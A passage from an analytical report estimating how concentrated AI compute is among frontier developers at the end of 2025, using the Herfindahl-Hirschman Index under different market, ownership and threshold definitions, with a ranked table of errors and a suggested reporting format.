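If the missing developers are all small, a total of about 0.7 million H100e among them would lower the HHI to 1,800. In that case, the HHI is above that threshold only if the five have more than about 90% of the market. A single missing developer of any size couldn't lower the HHI below about 1,816, because it would add its own squared share. Two missing developers with 500,000 H100e each would reduce it to about 1,740.

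Epoch AI believes that the five developers on its list had the most compute of any AI developers in 2025 and 2026. If so, no developer missing from the list had more than SpaceXAI's 615,000 H100e. This gives an upper limit for each missing developer's compute, but not for their combined compute.

Several Chinese developers with well-known models seem to be far below that limit. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, an article by Epoch AI, finds that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Together, these two therefore spent less than $680 million, which would rent at most about 39,000 H100e for a year at $2 an hour.

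*The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) examines a leaked transcript of a meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors. Liang reportedly said DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. That is roughly 10,000 H100e. The paper also discusses Meituan, a delivery company that says it trained a large model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. The chips' limited memory suggests they were similar to Huawei's Ascend 910B, in which case the cluster had about 17,000 H100e.

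These figures are minimums because neither company has disclosed all the compute it uses. For example, the Huawei allocation doesn't include the Nvidia chips that DeepSeek appears to reserve for its most important training.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is much larger and harder to measure. The research firm Omdia estimated that ByteDance ordered about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024. These would equal about 230,000 H100e if they were all as fast as an H100, but only about 34,000 if they were all H20s, the slower model Nvidia designed for China. ByteDance also rents chips abroad. The Decoder reports that ByteDance plans to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud, which would add about 90,000 H100e.

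ByteDance may soon be among the largest developers. According to Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026), the company was considering more than doubling its capital spending in 2026. That spending would include buildings and equipment for its other businesses.

Estimates of the compute available to all of China give an upper bound on what its developers could have together. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, for a total of 2.8 million H100e (90% range 1.8 to 4.8 million). Rented chips account for about 1 million of this and are the least certain part. The remaining 1.8 million fits reasonably well with Epoch AI's research summary *AI chips*, which says that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in China.

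In a companion article, ChinaTalk estimates how much compute China's AI services need and also arrives at 2.8 million. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the second estimate depends on the assumption that 20% of China's chips are working at any moment. Assuming 10% would give 5.6 million, and 30% would give 1.9 million. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* mentions another estimate, that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. That would be near the bottom of ChinaTalk's range.

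Only part of this compute belongs in a market of frontier developers, since Chinese companies also use AI chips for recommendations, surveillance and other purposes. Two scenarios give an idea of the range:

- The low scenario takes ChinaTalk's estimate of running workloads, leaves out recommendations, surveillance and military uses, and allows for idle capacity and a separate pool of chips for training. This gives about 0.42 million H100e.
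- The high scenario assigns half of the 2.8 million to frontier developers, as Epoch AI does for Google and Meta. This gives 1.4 million.

If ten equal developers share the missing compute, the HHI is about 1,950 in the low scenario and 1,500 in the high one. If we assume only that no missing developer is larger than SpaceXAI, the HHI is between 1,940 and 1,985 in the low scenario and between 1,470 and 1,620 in the high one. The evidence is therefore not enough to tell whether the HHI of frontier developers is above or below 1,800.

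Both scenarios leave out Microsoft's and Amazon's own laboratories. Epoch AI says it knows little about their scale and that they may have a great deal of compute. Including them would lower the HHI further, unless one were very large.

### Shares of the world's compute

Defining the market as all AI compute changes the result far more. Measured against the 20 million H100e that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025, the five developers have a combined share of 31% and contribute only about 210 points to the HHI. This measures how close the largest developers are to using most of the world's AI compute, which is a different question from how concentrated compute is among frontier developers.

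The developers' estimates cover compute in use, so they should be compared with the 16 million H100e that were running, assuming installation takes three months. With that total, the five developers have 38% of the market and contribute about 325 points.

If installation takes six months, the total falls to 12 million. A longer delay also means that less of Google's and Meta's fleets was running, so DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs would have had less compute too. With their estimates lowered to match, the five developers' combined share is about 47% and their contribution is about 490 points. Leaving the estimates unchanged would overstate the share at 51%.

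An analyst needs a limit on the largest unlisted user's compute to turn 325 points into a range for the whole market. Based on Epoch AI's splits, Meta's recommendation systems used about 0.8 million H100e, and Google's internal products, excluding DeepMind's models, used about 0.7 million. If no unlisted user had more than 1 million and the total was 16 million, the upper bound would be about 710. By this measure, no small group of developers dominated the market at the end of 2025.

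That could change quickly. Epoch AI gives a deliberately simple illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute between them and grow a third faster than the total. Their combined share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. If the two companies split that share equally, their contribution to the HHI rises from 200 points to 800 and then to 3,200. Epoch AI doubts that the supply of chips could sustain such growth without dramatic economic change.

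### Owners instead of users

A register of owners would list Google with 5 million H100e, Meta with 2.25 million, SpaceX with about 0.55 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic with close to none. Google would have 64% of the five companies' total, and the HHI would be about 4,990, more than twice the figure for users. Leaving out chips that Google and Meta had bought but weren't yet running would lower the HHI only to about 4,600.

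This measures which of the five could withhold chips from others, which matters for competition and for enforcing rules through chip owners. It is a poor guide to who can train the largest models, since OpenAI may have used more compute than any other developer while owning almost none.

An owners' register lists the missing compute under other names. In Epoch AI's owners dataset, OpenAI's chips count mostly as Microsoft's, Oracle's or CoreWeave's, and most of Anthropic's count as Amazon's or Google's. The same happens with Chinese developers. *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2025) describes ByteDance as a major source of Oracle's growth and the reason for much of the data center construction in Johor, Malaysia. An owners' register would attribute Oracle's chips in Johor to Oracle.

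According to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By the end of June it had also signed leases worth $321.4 billion that hadn't yet started. At Colossus's hardware cost of $35,000 per chip, the $482 million would have bought at most about 14,000 chips, while Anthropic was already using 1.19 million H100e.

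The gap between the compute Anthropic owns and the compute it uses may narrow. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the company intends to set up its own data centers. A comparison of owners over the next few years could then show Anthropic as a large new holder even if its share of compute in use hadn't changed.

Rental contracts can also move compute between developers without any change in ownership. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent Colossus 1, which has roughly 280,000 H100e. Moving this compute from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the December estimates would raise the HHI of users to about 2,350 and leave the HHI of owners unchanged. Counting it under both developers would give a user HHI of 2,210, so a double count of this size wouldn't be obvious from the HHI.

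Contracts like this also mean that the December figures no longer describe the market well. Google agreed to rent about 280,000 H100e from SpaceX starting in October 2026, and OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025.

### Laboratories, parent companies and cloud partners

Google and Meta use their chips for more than their AI laboratories, so the result depends on whether the laboratory or the whole company is counted as the holder. Counting all the compute that the two companies use themselves, but not what Google rents to customers, gives Google about 2.3 million H100e and Meta 1.8 million. The HHI rises only slightly, to about 2,290, but Google becomes the largest user and OpenAI falls to third place. In a world market of 16 million H100e, the five companies contribute about 525 points to the HHI,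 compared with 325 for the laboratories.

Counting whole companies makes sense for estimating how much compute a company could shift to frontier AI in an emergency or a race. Counting laboratories is better for estimating what developers were spending on frontier AI at the time. Neither definition is exact, partly because Epoch AI doesn't know how much of DeepMind's research supports Google's advertising and other core products.

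Estimates of a developer's compute also depend on whether they include the chips that cloud companies use to serve its models. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that OpenAI doesn't pay for and probably can't redirect to research. Epoch AI leaves this compute out. It does include the compute that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to serve Anthropic's models, because Anthropic pays for that compute and reports all the revenue as its own.

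The estimates therefore include about 10% of Anthropic's compute that they would exclude if it were OpenAI's. Removing it raises the HHI by only about 15 points. Adding Microsoft's service to OpenAI's total, at Epoch AI's high estimate of 25%, has a larger effect, giving an HHI of about 2,330. The case for adding it has weakened because OpenAI stopped receiving a share of this revenue when it renegotiated its agreement with Microsoft in April 2026.

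### The errors in order of size

Each row in the table changes one thing from the starting point of 2,220.

| Change | HHI | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute compute to owners instead of users | 4,990 | +2,770 |
| Use 20 million H100e worldwide as the market, counting only the five | 210 | −2,010 |
| Apply a threshold of 1 million H100e | 3,410 | +1,190 |
| Add half of China's compute, split between ten developers | 1,500 | −710 |
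| Add ten developers with 100,000 each | 1,660 | −560 |
| Add ten developers with 50,000 each | 1,900 | −320 |
| Put DeepMind at the top of its interval | 2,450 | +230 |
| Include OpenAI models that Microsoft serves | 2,330 | +110 |
| Count Google's and Meta's other uses | 2,290 | +70 |
| Use the higher estimate for SpaceXAI | 2,210 | −10 |
| Apply a threshold of 50,500 H100e to each developer's total | 2,220 | 0 |

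The last row uses the 8-bit reading of the cluster threshold in the US proposal of 2024. If this threshold were applied to each developer's total use, it would omit none of the five. Even the low end of SpaceXAI's interval is about eleven times the threshold. It would also have omitted none of them a year earlier, when the lowest figure in any of their intervals was Meta's 124,000.

A threshold of 50,500 H100e could still omit smaller developers and make the HHI too high. But the true HHI would be under 1,800 only if at least fourteen developers just below the threshold were missing. The known figures for DeepSeek, Meituan, MiniMax and Zhipu AI total less than 70,000 H100e, and omitting that much would raise the HHI by only about 50 points.

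This result depends on the rule counting the compute that developers use. If the rule counted only chips that a developer owns, the same threshold would probably omit Anthropic and might omit OpenAI, which are two of the three largest users. Counting compute by owner would then distort the estimate far more than the threshold itself. The choice of market has a similar effect, because an analyst who divides by the wrong total will get the wrong shares even if the threshold barely changes the HHI among developers.

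The threshold of 1 million H100e is the exception because it removes even large developers. It equals about 16% of the five developers' combined compute, compared with 0.8% for a threshold of 50,500 H100e. An analyst should therefore compare a threshold with the size of the market before treating it as harmless.

### How to report the estimate

A short form with six entries gives readers what they need to judge an estimate or compare it with another. For frontier developers in December 2025 it could look like this:

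| Entry | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Holder | The developer that uses the compute, whoever owns it; excludes parent companies' other products and OpenAI models that Microsoft serves |
| Market | Compute in operation at frontier developers in the United States and China on December 31, 2025, in H100e; excludes Microsoft's and Amazon's laboratories |
| Threshold | None stated; the list has the five largest developers, so the assumed limit for any other is 615,000 H100e |
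| Coverage | 81 to 94% |
| Total | 6.5 to 7.5 million H100e: the five medians plus 0.4 to 1.4 million for Chinese developers |
| Bounds | HHI of 1,470 to 1,985; an error in one of the five estimates could widen this to about 1,390 to 2,210 |

If there is room for only one sentence, it could read: "At the end of 2025, the HHI of compute in use at American and Chinese frontier developers was probably between 1,400 and 2,200, and the largest uncertainty was how much compute the Chinese developers had."
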